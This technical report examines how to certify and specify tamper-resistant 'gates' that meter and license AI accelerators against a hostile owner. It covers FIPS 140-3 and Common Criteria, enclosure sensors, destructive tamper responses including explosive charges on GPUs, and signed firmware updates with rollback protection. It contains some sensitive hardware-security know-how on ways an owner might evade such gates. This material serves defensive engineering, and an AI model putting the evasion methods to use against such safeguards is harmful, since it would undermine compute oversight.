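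The second candidate, NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), covers the computer around the accelerator. It comes from the US certification scheme and applies to servers, desktops and laptops. Its core requirements concern protected firmware and secure start-up. NIAP lists graphics processors among a platform's components, so a server full of accelerators could be a target of evaluation. A single accelerator board probably would not qualify, because the profile is for machines that host operating systems, virtualisation systems or several applications.

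For servers in a physically secure data centre, the profile relies on the building and adds no physical protection, although a stricter use case does. In every case, NIAP assumes that the administrator is trusted and acts in the organisation's interest, and it does not expect the platform to withstand a malicious one. The administrator of a data centre that wants to evade its licences works for the attacker, so cannot be trusted in this way.

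Both profiles lack requirements for four things that a compute gate needs:

- **Trustworthy metering.** Neither profile requires a usage meter that the owner cannot turn back, even with an update or a factory reset. DSC-iTC allows keys installed at manufacture to persist after a reset, and a gate's profile could demand the same of its meter.
- **Refusal to run.** A security component can reject a bad signature while the accelerator beside it carries on. A gate's profile has to cover the connection between the two, including what happens when someone cuts it.
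- **Rules approved by several parties.** DSC-iTC distinguishes an owner's administrator from a manufacturer's administrator but lets products merge the two roles. A gate's profile would have to require signatures from an agreed number of parties before new rules take effect.
- **A hostile owner.** The profile would have to name the owner as a threat and drop every assumption that depends on the owner's cooperation. It would also need a much higher level of vulnerability analysis than VAN.1.

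Adding a few requirements to either profile would not be enough, because the assumption of a friendly owner or administrator affects the rest of each profile. NIAP also doesn't allow its platform profile to be combined with any other profile or add-on module. DSC-iTC publishes a list of permitted combinations, so an add-on for gates is conceivable there if the group agrees to it.

There appears to be no published or publicly drafted protection profile for AI accelerators. The closest related draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026), proposes a common format for attestation results from Intel processors combined with confidential-computing Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. This "profile" is a data format that would help different parties read the same attestation, but it sets no security requirements for the GPU.

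### Certificates that accelerators hold

Nvidia's H100 has a FIPS 140 Level 2 certificate, number 5446, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia obtain the certificate. The certificate is useful evidence about the GPU's cryptography. It provides little evidence about how securely the H100 would control access to compute, because Level 2 requires that tampering leave signs but does not require the device to respond actively to it.

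Another Nvidia module, Vera PSC, entered NIST's process on 21 August 2026, according to the *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs, an academic project that archives certification records. The module's name suggests that it is a security controller in Nvidia's Vera processor, which works alongside Nvidia's newest GPUs. NIST's list of 30 November shows no Nvidia module, but NIST hides nine of the 181 entries, so Vera PSC may be one of those nine or may have finished the process.

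Several other data-centre security processors are in laboratory testing. As of 28 November, NIST's *IUT List* of modules under test includes two chips from Axiado, a maker of security processors for servers, and the secure enclaves in two generations of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's server-management controllers. These could provide tested building blocks for a gate in the surrounding server. However, NIST provides the list as a marketing service for vendors, and an entry means only that a contract exists and that the laboratory has the module and its documents.

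### Cost and waiting times

Common Criteria evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Patel. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that fees, laboratory work and consultants for FIPS 140-3 can easily exceed $200,000 over 18 to 30 months. Neither estimate is official, and both cover products much simpler than a flexHEG device.

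The cost of certification is a minor obstacle for a product sold in large numbers. If certifying a gate cost $1 million and covered 100,000 accelerators, it would add $10 to the cost of each. The delay is more serious. The H100 went on sale in 2022 and entered FIPS testing on 22 February 2024. It was still in laboratory testing in August 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*. By then, Nvidia was already selling the next generation.

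After the laboratory submits its report, the module joins a queue for government review, and until recently that queue was very long. Amazon's Nitro Card Security Engine, a module for data-centre servers, joined it in May 2025. It spent 329 days in two waiting stages and then 25 days in review, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, estimated that the whole programme had about 15 staff for 236 modules, and reported that it aimed to have no queue by mid-2026.

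The programme has come close. Vera PSC waited only 22 days for its review to begin. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) records 244 modules in the process on 24 July 2026, and by 30 November the number listed by NIST had fallen to 181. Thirteen of the modules displayed on NIST's list were waiting for a review, and nine had waited 33 days or less. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. ABI Research's figure of almost two years before a review can begin is therefore out of date.

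Most of the remaining delay probably comes before and during laboratory testing. NIST counted 226 modules at that stage. Two of the oldest entries, listed since March 2024, are embedded security modules from the chip company Marvell, which is seeking Level 3 for both. Components of this kind might go inside an accelerator. Some modules may be on hold while the vendor fixes problems, so the listing dates do not measure how long the tests themselves take.

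Attempts to shorten the queue can also reduce the value of a certificate. The testing company atsec explains in *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* that the interim certificates the programme issued in 2024 involved a less rigorous review and were valid for two years instead of five. Lawlor reports that the interim certificates did not greatly reduce waiting times. A controller that requires FIPS validation should check which kind of review the module received.

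### A FIPS-style standard for AI hardware

O'Gara and colleagues propose standards for AI hardware modelled on FIPS 140, with routine audits to check that devices comply. They suggest requirements similar to Levels 3 and 4, extended to cover side channels (signals such as power consumption or timing that can reveal secrets) and the special demands of high-performance hardware.

The second extension is needed because much existing research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. An AI accelerator uses hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must release heat while still keeping attackers out. A false alarm rate that is tolerable for one encryption device could also disrupt a cluster of thousands of accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues note that researchers have not yet tested existing protections extensively on such chips, and that the available components were designed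 with other attackers in mind. They present the standard as a starting point that needs much more research.

A FIPS-style standard would have fixed tests, which would let a buyer or treaty body compare products from competing manufacturers, and numbered levels, which are easy to put into a contract or regulation. But stronger Level 3 and 4 requirements would still mainly protect keys. O'Gara and colleagues leave open which quantities a gate should meter, how it could meter them securely, and how several parties could issue licences together. Without answers to those questions, nobody can write fixed tests for the gate's main functions. A fixed list of tests also becomes outdated when attackers find new methods, while a VAN.5 evaluation has to consider those methods.

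Common Criteria is the better starting point because it allows a new security problem to be defined now and gives the evaluator some freedom in how to attack the product. If several gates are evaluated this way, the tests that prove useful could later go into a FIPS-style standard.

### Combining two frameworks

| Need | Most suitable framework | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cryptography and protected keys | FIPS 140-3, at Level 3 or 4 for physical security | Does not cover control of the accelerator |
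| Resistance to a hostile owner | Common Criteria with VAN.5 | Little recognition outside Europe at this level |
| Metering, refusal to run and rules approved by several parties | Common Criteria with a new protection profile | Nobody has published such a profile |
| A root of trust that many chips can reuse | SESIP or PSA Certified | The complete chip still needs an evaluation |
| Secure firmware in the surrounding server | NIAP's platform profile | Trusts the administrator |
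| Frequent independent checks of new firmware | Open Compute Project reviews | No physical tests |
| A high-level certificate valid throughout the EU | EUCC | Binds no state outside the EU |

For a gate with a hostile owner, the best combination is FIPS 140-3 for the cryptographic module and Common Criteria, with a new profile and VAN.5, for the whole gate. Common Criteria does not assess the strength of cryptographic algorithms, so national schemes add their own rules. According to Patel, the US scheme, for example, requires a separate NIST certificate for each algorithm covered by a NIST validation programme. Because FIPS 140-3 covers the cryptography in detail, the Common Criteria evaluation can focus on whether the owner can bypass the module, reset the meter or keep the accelerator running without a licence.

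The boundaries of the two evaluations must be compatible. The FIPS module might be a security processor in one part of the chip, while the Common Criteria target also includes the meter, the rules and the circuits that stop the accelerator. Both certificates must apply to the hardware and firmware that the manufacturer actually ships. Patel finds recurring mismatches, such as an algorithm certificate that comes from a different processor, omits the key size that the product uses, or predates the latest patch. Any of these stops the evaluation until the developer obtains the right certificate, so the developer should check for them before paying a laboratory to begin.

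## Specifying tamper resistance

A laboratory can test whether a gate responds correctly and in time to a particular kind of attack by someone with particular resources. It cannot test whether the gate "cannot be tampered with", because nobody can try every attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), for example, calls for accelerators that protect AI models even when "the hardware itself is physically attacked". The aim is sensible, but an evaluator also needs to know which attacks count, how fast the hardware must react and what it must do.

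An enclosure for a gate has to keep tools from reaching the accelerator and its memory, or at least detect the attempt. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that TEE.fail, one of the cheap physical attacks of 2025, defeated the latest confidential-computing protections from all three major chipmakers.

### Detecting an intrusion

The simplest detector is a seal that stays visibly broken once someone has opened a cover. Nuclear inspectors combine seals with cameras that record around the clock. Petrie and Aarne think both would be fairly simple to adapt, since most data centres already have cameras. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but it would be difficult to secretly defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators. A seal needs no power and never destroys a chip by mistake, but it reveals tampering only when an inspector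 looks at it.

A conductive mesh is a fine pattern of wire in the walls of the enclosure. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge), which can change when someone damages the wires. A hole small enough to fit between the wires may not change either one, so a requirement for a mesh should state the smallest hole the mesh must detect.

Radio sensing covers the space inside the enclosure as well as its walls. A transmitter sends out radio waves, a receiver records how they reflect, and a foreign object alters the pattern. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that tests of one prototype had used only metallic probes. The original design, from 2022, relied on attackers being unable to predict how their tampering would affect the signal, but *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) points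 out that a determined attacker might copy or simulate the enclosure to find out. This is a serious problem for a gate because its owner may have thousands of identical devices to study. The 2025 design adds a surface that can change how the waves reflect. The waves must also reach every part of the enclosure, which is difficult in a computer that was not designed for radio sensing.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. If those differences are in the enclosure's wall, damaging the wall changes the measurements and the device can no longer derive its key, even without a battery. Researchers have built 115 such covers and tested them against physical attacks and environmental changes, aiming for protection comparable to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3.

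Deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensing can respond in roughly a millisecond. O'Gara and colleagues describe a circuit that derives the key at start-up and then switches to active monitoring. Losing the key stops the accelerator only if the key encrypts something the accelerator needs. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting its firmware, but warn that a sophisticated attacker who obtained the firmware once, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer, could unlock every device. Encrypting data that is unique to each chip, such as its calibration values, would avoid this problem.

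Sensors can detect some attacks that leave the enclosure's walls intact. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* lists sensors for temperature, light, voltage, pressure and probes, each type detecting a specific attack. Petrie and Aarne add sensors for radiation, lasers and the rate of temperature change. They recommend a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot disable the whole system by attacking one point. The device should also check its sensors at start-up.

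Active sensors need power even while the accelerator is in a warehouse or on a ship. Petrie and Aarne propose a battery. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest powering the devices throughout shipment, much as some goods are kept refrigerated. A requirement should state how long the battery must last and what the device does when it runs low. If the device does nothing, the owner can wait for the battery to run out and then open the enclosure. If the device erases its keys, accelerators left in storage too long become unusable.

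### Responding to an intrusion

The mildest response to tampering is for the accelerator to stop sending the "all OK" signal that it normally sends at frequent intervals. The controller investigates any device that misses a signal. A broken network cable also stops the signal, so a missed signal should lead to an inspection and not to anything irreversible. This response is of little use where inspectors cannot go.

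A stronger response is to erase the device's secret keys, which some commercial security modules already do. This protects confidential data and stops the attacker from using the device's identity, but the accelerator may still be able to compute. O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing a key that the accelerator needs to start, or the calibration values for its connections to other hardware.

The strongest response is to disable the accelerator permanently. Petrie and Aarne compare three options:

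- Capacitors can send a destructive voltage through the chip. This requires no change to the main chip, so it suits existing designs.
- Antifuses are tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage. Petrie and Aarne consider them highly effective, but the manufacturer has to design them into the chip.
- Nanothermite is a material that releases intense heat when ignited. It is the most experimental of the three.

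Physical destruction has been publicly tested at least once. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Florentine F, 2025) reports eight trials of small explosive charges on GPUs. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The talk calls the method reliable when the charge is properly positioned, but it reports only one trial of each successful arrangement. None of the trials used a charge connected to a tamper sensor. Permits, safe handling and transport remain unresolved, and a data centre with 100,000 such devices would hold a considerable quantity of explosives.

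### What the standards require

For a module made of several chips, such as an accelerator board, the physical requirements of FIPS 140-3 are roughly as follows.

| Level | Barrier | Response | Abnormal temperature and voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating | None | No requirement |
| 2 | Opaque, tamper-evident covering, with seals or pick-resistant locks on doors and covers | None | No requirement |
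| 3 | Strong enclosure or hard coating, with vents that prevent undetected probing | Erases secrets when someone opens a door or cover | Testing or active protection |
| 4 | Envelope that detects intrusion from any direction | Erases unprotected secrets immediately | Active protection, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

Level 3 is weak for a gate with a hostile owner, because the owner may cut through a wall instead of opening a cover. Level 4 is much better, and its tamper detection must keep working as long as the module holds unprotected secrets, even without external power. But at both levels, a module can pass by erasing its keys even if the accelerator keeps computing.

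Level 4 modules are rare. Petrie and Aarne counted four in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM module. It is unclear how well the current ones would withstand an attack by a state, partly because their makers publish little about how the protection works.

Common Criteria puts its physical-protection requirements in the FPT_PHP family, which has three components. FPT_PHP.1 requires that someone can determine whether tampering has occurred, so a good seal may satisfy it. FPT_PHP.2 also requires the product to monitor specified parts and notify a specified person or role. A gate should notify the controller or an inspector, since the owner's administrator may be doing the tampering. FPT_PHP.3 requires the product to resist specified kinds of tampering by responding automatically, so that all its functional requirements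 continue to hold.

That last condition is very useful for a gate. If the security target also requires that the accelerator run only with a valid licence, a device that erases its keys but lets the accelerator keep running fails FPT_PHP.3, while one that disables the accelerator can pass. But the developer chooses which kinds of tampering to list, and a requirement that lists only "opening the lid" is easy to meet and nearly worthless. A protection profile for gates should therefore set a minimum list.

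### A testable requirement

"The enclosure shall prevent tampering" is too vague to test. A better version might read as follows, with figures that are only illustrative:

> The attacker is the device's owner, who has High attack potential, unlimited access and 20 spare devices. If the attacker makes an opening wider than 0.5 mm anywhere in the enclosure, the device shall detect it within 10 milliseconds. It shall erase its device key and start-up key within a further 10 milliseconds, and permanently disable the accelerator within one second. It shall do so when the accelerator is idle, at full power or switched off, with coolant between 5 and 60 °C, and for up to 12 months without external power.

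A laboratory can now make openings of the stated size under each condition, time the response, try to recover the keys and try to run a job. The 10-millisecond limit rules out a PUF without active sensing. The developer should justify the limit by showing that an attacker could not reach the keys or interrupt the response within that time. The operating conditions matter because the attacker can choose when to attack, and would presumably prefer a cold device with a nearly empty battery.

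This requirement covers only attacks that make an opening. Attacks through an intact wall, for example with radiation or abnormal voltages, need separate requirements. Attempts to feed the sensors false readings also need separate requirements, and the evaluator needs freedom to experiment when testing for such attempts.

### Heat, repairs and size

According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure for Nvidia's B200 must let out up to 1,200 W of heat. Their figure dates from April 2025 and newer chips may run hotter, so a requirement should state the heat output of the actual product.

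If the barrier is a thin layer between the chip and its cooling plate, nearly all the heat has to pass through it. The temperature difference across the layer is Pd/(kA), where P is the heat flow, d the thickness, k the thermal conductivity and A the area. For a heat flow of 1,200 W, a layer 0.1 mm thick and a chip surface of 16 square centimetres, the difference depends heavily on the material. Polyimide, a plastic common in flexible circuits, has a conductivity of about 0.2 W/(m·K), which gives a difference of 375 °C. Copper, at about 400 W/(m·K), gives 0.2 °C. An ordinary plastic sensor film would overheat the chip, so a mesh in this position needs an electrical insulator that conducts heat well, such as certain ceramics.

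The alternative is to put the cooling plate inside the enclosure, so that air or liquid carries the heat out. Air cooling needs openings in the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal foam, which blocks any straight path inside and whose shape a radio sensor can monitor. With liquid cooling, the pipes can pass through the wall, perhaps with a similar protective layer. Alternatively, the liquid inside can circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no coolant crosses the wall. In either case, the sensors have to tolerate the rapid temperature changes when a large job starts or stops.

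Repairs are easier to plan for if the enclosure is small. Suppose 5% of accelerators fail each year and nobody may open a sealed enclosure. The chance of lasting a year without a failure is 95% for an enclosure with one accelerator, 81% for a tray of four, and 2.5% for a rack of 72. If the rack holds 80 accelerators but needs only 72, the chance that enough still work after a year rises to 98%. Over three years, about 11 of the 80 would fail, so the rack would need more spares. Petrie and Aarne note that spares suit systems like the NVL72, in which accelerators connect through central switches, better than Google's grid layouts, where one failed device complicates the routing of data.

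Larger enclosures are still probably quicker to develop, because they need less adaptation to each accelerator, but an attacker who defeats one gains many accelerators. Cost also limits the design. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the whole flexHEG system could add 1–2% to costs in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with high-level support. For an accelerator priced at $30,000, that is $300–600, $1,500 or $6,000, which would have to cover the guarantee processor as well as the enclosure.

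There is little public evidence on how well any enclosure meets these constraints. TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a hiring post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h claims that its product prevents even nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites "Happel (2026)" on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators, but the reference is to TamperSec's website. No independent tests of the product appear to have been published, so claims about it should not yet count as evidence that a requirement is achievable.

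### False alarms

Suppose each device has one false alarm every thousand years on average. A fleet of 100,000 devices would then have 100 a year, about two a week. If every alarm destroys a $30,000 accelerator, the annual loss is $3 million, or 0.1% of the fleet's cost. At this rate, Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run on 16,000 accelerators would have had two or three false alarms on top of the 466 interruptions it had. That seems tolerable, though the rate is assumed rather than measured.

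A false-alarm rate of 0.001 per device-year would also be hard to demonstrate. If a test produces no false alarms, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of device-years tested. A developer would therefore have to run 3,000 devices for a year without a false alarm. The developer could disconnect the destructive part during the test, but would need to expose the sensors to realistic heat, vibration and maintenance.

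Losses in a single event can also far exceed the average. A cooling failure or an earthquake might trigger the tamper response in thousands of devices at once, so the requirement should list events that must not trigger it. Larger enclosures also concentrate losses. With one enclosure per 72-accelerator rack and the same false-alarm rate per enclosure, the fleet would have only one or two false alarms a year. The expected loss would still be 100 accelerators a year, but they would be lost a whole rack at a time.

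Adding sensors tends to add false alarms. If ten sensors can each trigger the response, each may cause only 0.0001 false alarms a year to keep the total at 0.001. Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce false alarms, but each type detects a specific attack, so a real attack might set off only one. The device could instead pause the accelerator after an ambiguous reading and destroy it only after a clear breach. This makes many false alarms recoverable, but it gives a real attacker more time.

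False alarms also make cheating easier to hide. An owner who normally loses 100 accelerators a year to false alarms could damage a few more while practising an attack and blame the sensors. The owner should therefore have to hand over every disabled device for examination.

### Tamper evidence or tamper response

Ansari bases the case for tamper evidence on nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency combines accounts of declared material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. These do not physically prevent a state from diverting uranium, but the state cannot count on doing so unnoticed. A registry could serve as the equivalent accounts of chips. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, unlike off-switches built into chips.

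Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence for verifying past use but say that a promise about future use needs a tamper response. An owner who promises to run only licensed jobs can later break the promise by removing the gate, so the promise is credible only if removing the gate also disables the accelerator.

Much of this disagreement is about time. If inspectors visit every 90 days, an owner who could open the enclosures quickly after one visit might complete a training run as long as Llama 3's (54 days) before the next. Tamper evidence can prevent the run only if detecting the tampering and acting on it takes less time than modifying the chips and finishing the run. Nuclear safeguards face the same problem, and the International Atomic Energy Agency bases its detection goals on how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into a weapon. Cameras and "all OK" signals could reduce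 detection time to minutes, but governments might still take months to agree on a response.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to check past use without an enclosure around each chip. Their device records fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, which an auditor can later compare with the operator's records. The design depends on the building having no other outside connection, so the building needs tamper evidence instead of each chip. They do not address the physical monitoring needed to ensure that there is no other connection.

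The best argument for Ansari's position is that a tamper response may not work against the attackers it is needed for. Petrie and Aarne themselves think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they cannot estimate the cost per device. A destructive response also creates a new way to commit sabotage, since anyone who can set off the sensors can destroy the accelerators.

In the short term, both positions lead to similar work. Petrie and Aarne's roadmap starts with a tamper-evident enclosure that could be ready in one to three years, and they estimate that adapting existing methods would take two to ten person-years. They give tamper resistance a lower priority, partly because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights. A device that only reports past use could reasonably be certified on tamper evidence alone, but a gate that enforces a licence against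 a hostile owner needs a tamper response because the licence governs future use.

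## Specifying authenticated upgrades

An update can change everything a gate does without anyone touching its enclosure. A gate that accepted no updates would avoid this danger but would keep every flaw it shipped with. The requirements must ensure that the gate accepts good updates and rejects bad ones, even though the owner controls the building, the network and the power supply during installation.

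Suppose researchers discover that version 7 of a gate's firmware undercounts usage for one kind of job, and the controller wants every chip to run a corrected version 8.

### From draft to delivery

The developers first assemble a package of the firmware, the rules, the weights of any component trained on data, and a label listing the version number and the compatible chip models. The signatures must cover this label as well as the code. Otherwise the owner could relabel version 6 as version 9 and install it.

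Next, a compiler turns the source code into the file that the chip will run. At least two parties should compile the code independently and obtain identical files. This prevents a compromised build computer from adding code that isn't in the source the reviewers read.

The parties then review the changes since version 7. If the certificate is to cover version 8, an evaluator may need to review them too. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that hiding a back door is much harder when partners who distrust each other must justify every design choice. They are discussing the original design, but updates need the same scrutiny because they offer another chance to insert a back door.

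Each party signs the fingerprint of the file it built itself, using a private key held in a hardware module that never releases it. A thief who breaks into the party's computers therefore cannot copy the key. Firmware and licences need separate keys because the licence key is in constant use and so more exposed, and stealing it should not also let a thief replace the firmware.

The signed package can travel by any channel, including a USB stick, since any alteration invalidates the signatures. However, signatures do not prevent an upgrade from being delayed. An owner can compare versions 7 and 8 to work out what was wrong with version 7, and may then put off installing the fix.

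### Checking and installing

The chip checks that enough different parties have signed the update. Sample code by Petrie and Aarne ignores a second signature from the same party, so that one party cannot reach a threshold of three by signing repeatedly. They also report that deliberately induced faults can make an unprotected device accept an invalid signature, and that a common defence is to repeat important steps and look for inconsistencies. A good requirement is that no single fault may cause the chip to accept an update it should reject. The chip should check the signatures again at every start-up in case someone has altered the stored copy.

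For components with changeable firmware, DSC-iTC requires that the firmware's integrity and authenticity be checked, and that the component can give others evidence of both. If either check fails, or the firmware is too old, the component must remain in a secure state. DSC-iTC expects most products to halt until someone resets them. Halting is safe for the controller, but it means a faulty update could stop a whole data centre, so the controller should try each update on a small share of the chips first.

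NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, SP 800-193 (Regenscheid, 2018), describes mechanisms to protect a platform against unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and recover rapidly and securely. The guidelines also apply to the firmware of graphics processors and network controllers, according to AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*.

A chip can recover from a failed installation if it writes version 8 to a separate area of memory and keeps version 7 until version 8 has started correctly. An evaluator can test this by cutting the power at a thousand different moments during installation. After each cut, the chip should start with one complete version and an unchanged usage meter.

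A hostile owner can exploit the recovery path. If the chip keeps its factory firmware for emergencies and exempts it from the version check, the owner can damage version 8 to get the factory version back. The recovery firmware should therefore be able to fetch and install an update but not to run jobs on the accelerator.

### Rollback protection

To refuse version 7 after installing version 8, the chip needs a record of the oldest version it may run. The record can be a row of fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. If each increase in the oldest allowed version uses one fuse, 64 fuses would last 16 years at four increases a year, but little more than five years at twelve. The chip can save fuses by blowing one only when an update fixes a security flaw. A counter in rewritable memory does not run out in practice, but the owner must be unable to reset it or replace the memory.

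The chip should start version 8, test it, advance the record, and only then accept jobs. If it rules out version 7 before version 8 has started successfully, a failed installation leaves it with no version it may run. DSC-iTC's rule allows any version equal to or newer than the last one, so the chip can reinstall version 8 if its copy becomes corrupted.

An owner could still avoid the upgrade by cutting the power each time before the record advances. Rollback protection only prevents a return from version 8 to an earlier version and cannot make the owner complete the installation.

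A requirement should mention rollback explicitly, because a general reference to firmware guidelines may not include it. NIST's older guidelines for start-up firmware, SP 800-147, only recommended rollback protection, according to an interview in Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193*.

### Revoking a stolen key

If someone steals a party's signing key, the other parties can sign an update that replaces it. Petrie and Aarne's design allows updates to change the list of approved signers. The update that replaces the key must also advance the rollback record, or the owner could reinstall the earlier version with its old list of keys.

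Replacing a key is usually better than deleting it. If updates need signatures from four of five parties, deleting one key means the remaining four must all sign, so any one of them can block every update. Losing keys can be as harmful as having them stolen. If two of the five parties lose theirs, nobody can ever update the chips again, not even to install replacement keys.

The owner can also prevent a revocation from reaching the chip, so revocation works against a hostile owner only if the chip needs something new from the controller to keep running.

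### Signatures for chips with long lives

A large quantum computer could derive the private key from the public key in the most common signature schemes, which would let its operator sign any update. Accelerators sold now may still be in use when such a computer exists. The code that checks the first signature is often in read-only memory, where an update cannot replace it, so it needs to use a quantum-resistant scheme from manufacture.

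Regenscheid (2026) identifies today's usual signature schemes, RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA, as vulnerable to quantum computers and mentions a draft NIST timetable for moving away from them. According to Thales TCT's *Quantum-Resistant Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes*, the US National Security Agency urged suppliers of national security systems in 2022 to sign firmware with quantum-resistant schemes immediately, and required support for those schemes by 2025.

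One replacement is ML-DSA, whose signatures are 2,420 to about 4,600 bytes long, compared with 384 for RSA-3072. The difference hardly matters here, because even five of the largest signatures add only about 23 kilobytes to a firmware file that may be several megabytes long.

LMS and XMSS, which NIST's *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (SP 800-208) approved in 2020, are a more cautious choice. Their security depends only on a property of hash functions, which compute fingerprints, and many other approved algorithms already rely on that property. Each private key consists of many one-time keys arranged in a tree, and a tree of height h allows 2^h signatures. DSC-iTC permits LMS trees of height 5 to 25, which allow 32 to about 33.5 million signatures. A height of 10 would allow weekly updates for almost 20 years. *Stateful Hash-Based Signature (SHBS) Benchmark Data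 for XMSS and LMS* (2025) notes that the choice of parameters also affects the size of the signatures and the work of checking them.

The signer must never use a one-time key twice, because reuse lets others forge signatures (Wiggers, *Hash-based Signatures*, 2026). Restoring an old backup could cause such reuse. SP 800-208 therefore requires signing in hardware modules that do not export the key, so the key is lost if the module breaks. After complaints about this restriction, NIST began a revision that would allow export with safeguards (NIST, *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures*). The revision was still in progress in April 2026, when the ICMC talk *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* said the current limits make the schemes much less practical. The restriction is less of a problem when several parties approve updates, since the others can replace a key that one party has lost.

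SLH-DSA also relies on hash functions and does not require keeping track of one-time keys, but its signatures are much larger than those of LMS. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) proposes versions with smaller signatures and faster checking for uses such as firmware, with a limit of 2^24 (about 16.8 million) signatures per key. This is a draft, and DSC-iTC's current profile does not list SLH-DSA as a permitted signature scheme. For now, LMS or XMSS looks like the best choice for the gate's read-only code if the parties can manage the one-time keys.

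### Who may authorise a change

If an update needs signatures from k of n parties, an attacker must capture k of them to pass a bad update. Any n − k + 1 parties can block a good update by refusing to sign. Two parties can block an update under either a 2-of-3 or a 4-of-5 scheme, but an attacker must capture four parties to pass a bad update under 4-of-5 and only two under 2-of-3.

The probabilities in the table assume, using invented figures, that each party independently has a 5% chance of being captured and a 10% chance of refusing a good update.

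| Rule | Captures that pass a bad update | Refusals that block a good one | Chance of a bad update | Chance of blocking a good one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 41% |

A good update is more likely to fail if it needs signatures from 4 of 5 parties than from 2 of 3, because two refusals block it in either case and more parties might refuse. Adding parties and choosing an intermediate threshold, such as 3 of 5, reduces both the risk of blocking a good update and the risk of approving a bad one. But the parties are unlikely to be independent. If two of three signers are close allies, a 2-of-3 rule may give them full control.

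Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, so their basic design requires every approver to sign new rules. This protects each state from the others but lets the most risk-tolerant approver limit how strict the rules can be. A state could also refuse to sign so that everyone's firmware expires, which would be especially tempting if it had found a way around the gate on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller group, perhaps a majority, renew the existing rules.

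Petrie and Aarne suggest that minor changes could need fewer signatures than changes to the whole system, but the chip must be able to distinguish the two by itself. It can check that a new usage limit falls within a fixed range, but not whether an update labelled a "security fix" also changes the rules. Changes to the list of signers or to the thresholds should need the most signatures, since a smaller group could otherwise use such changes to take control of everything else.

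### Secret updates and public logs

Anyone can prove that a party signed an update by showing the signature, but proving that the party signed nothing else is much harder, because a signature made in private leaves no public trace. Petrie and Aarne think such proof would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key. Even that evidence would be incomplete if someone copied the key before it entered those devices.

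Owners fear a secret update that steals their model weights. States also have to fear that another state will secretly keep looser rules for itself. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that, as an approver, agrees to stricter rules but secretly signs an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Attestation would reveal which rules a chip is running, but the state could claim that those chips had been lost in transit. One remedy they propose is to keep each approver's key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting updates. They leave the details to further research.

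LMS could help reveal secret signatures, since each signature includes the number of the one-time key that made it. If a module uses its keys strictly in order, a secret signature leaves a gap in the published series. This works only if nobody has a second copy of the key, so the key export that NIST plans to allow would weaken this check.

Another way to deal with the problem is a public log, a list of update fingerprints that the operator can add to but cannot delete from without detection. Web browsers already use such logs to expose improperly issued website certificates. If a gate rejects any update that lacks proof of a log entry, a secretly signed update may still exist, but it will not run. For a log with a million entries, the proof consists of about 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and it can be delivered with the update to a site without an internet connection.

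The log's operator might show one list to a particular chip and another to everyone else. To prevent this, the chip can require signatures from several independent witnesses confirming that they have seen the same list. The witnesses should not be the parties that approve updates, or one group could collude to defeat both checks. Extensions and licences need log entries too, because an extension alone can keep old rules in force. A log only makes updates visible, so someone still has to examine them.

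### Getting owners to install updates

Voluntary updates are enough for a device that only reports, because its attestation shows which version it runs, but a gate has to enforce new rules on owners who would prefer the old ones. Petrie and Aarne propose short-lived licences that each state a minimum firmware version. If the chip's version is too old or its licence runs out, the accelerator stops. The same mechanism makes revocations effective and prevents an owner from avoiding an update by repeatedly interrupting its installation.

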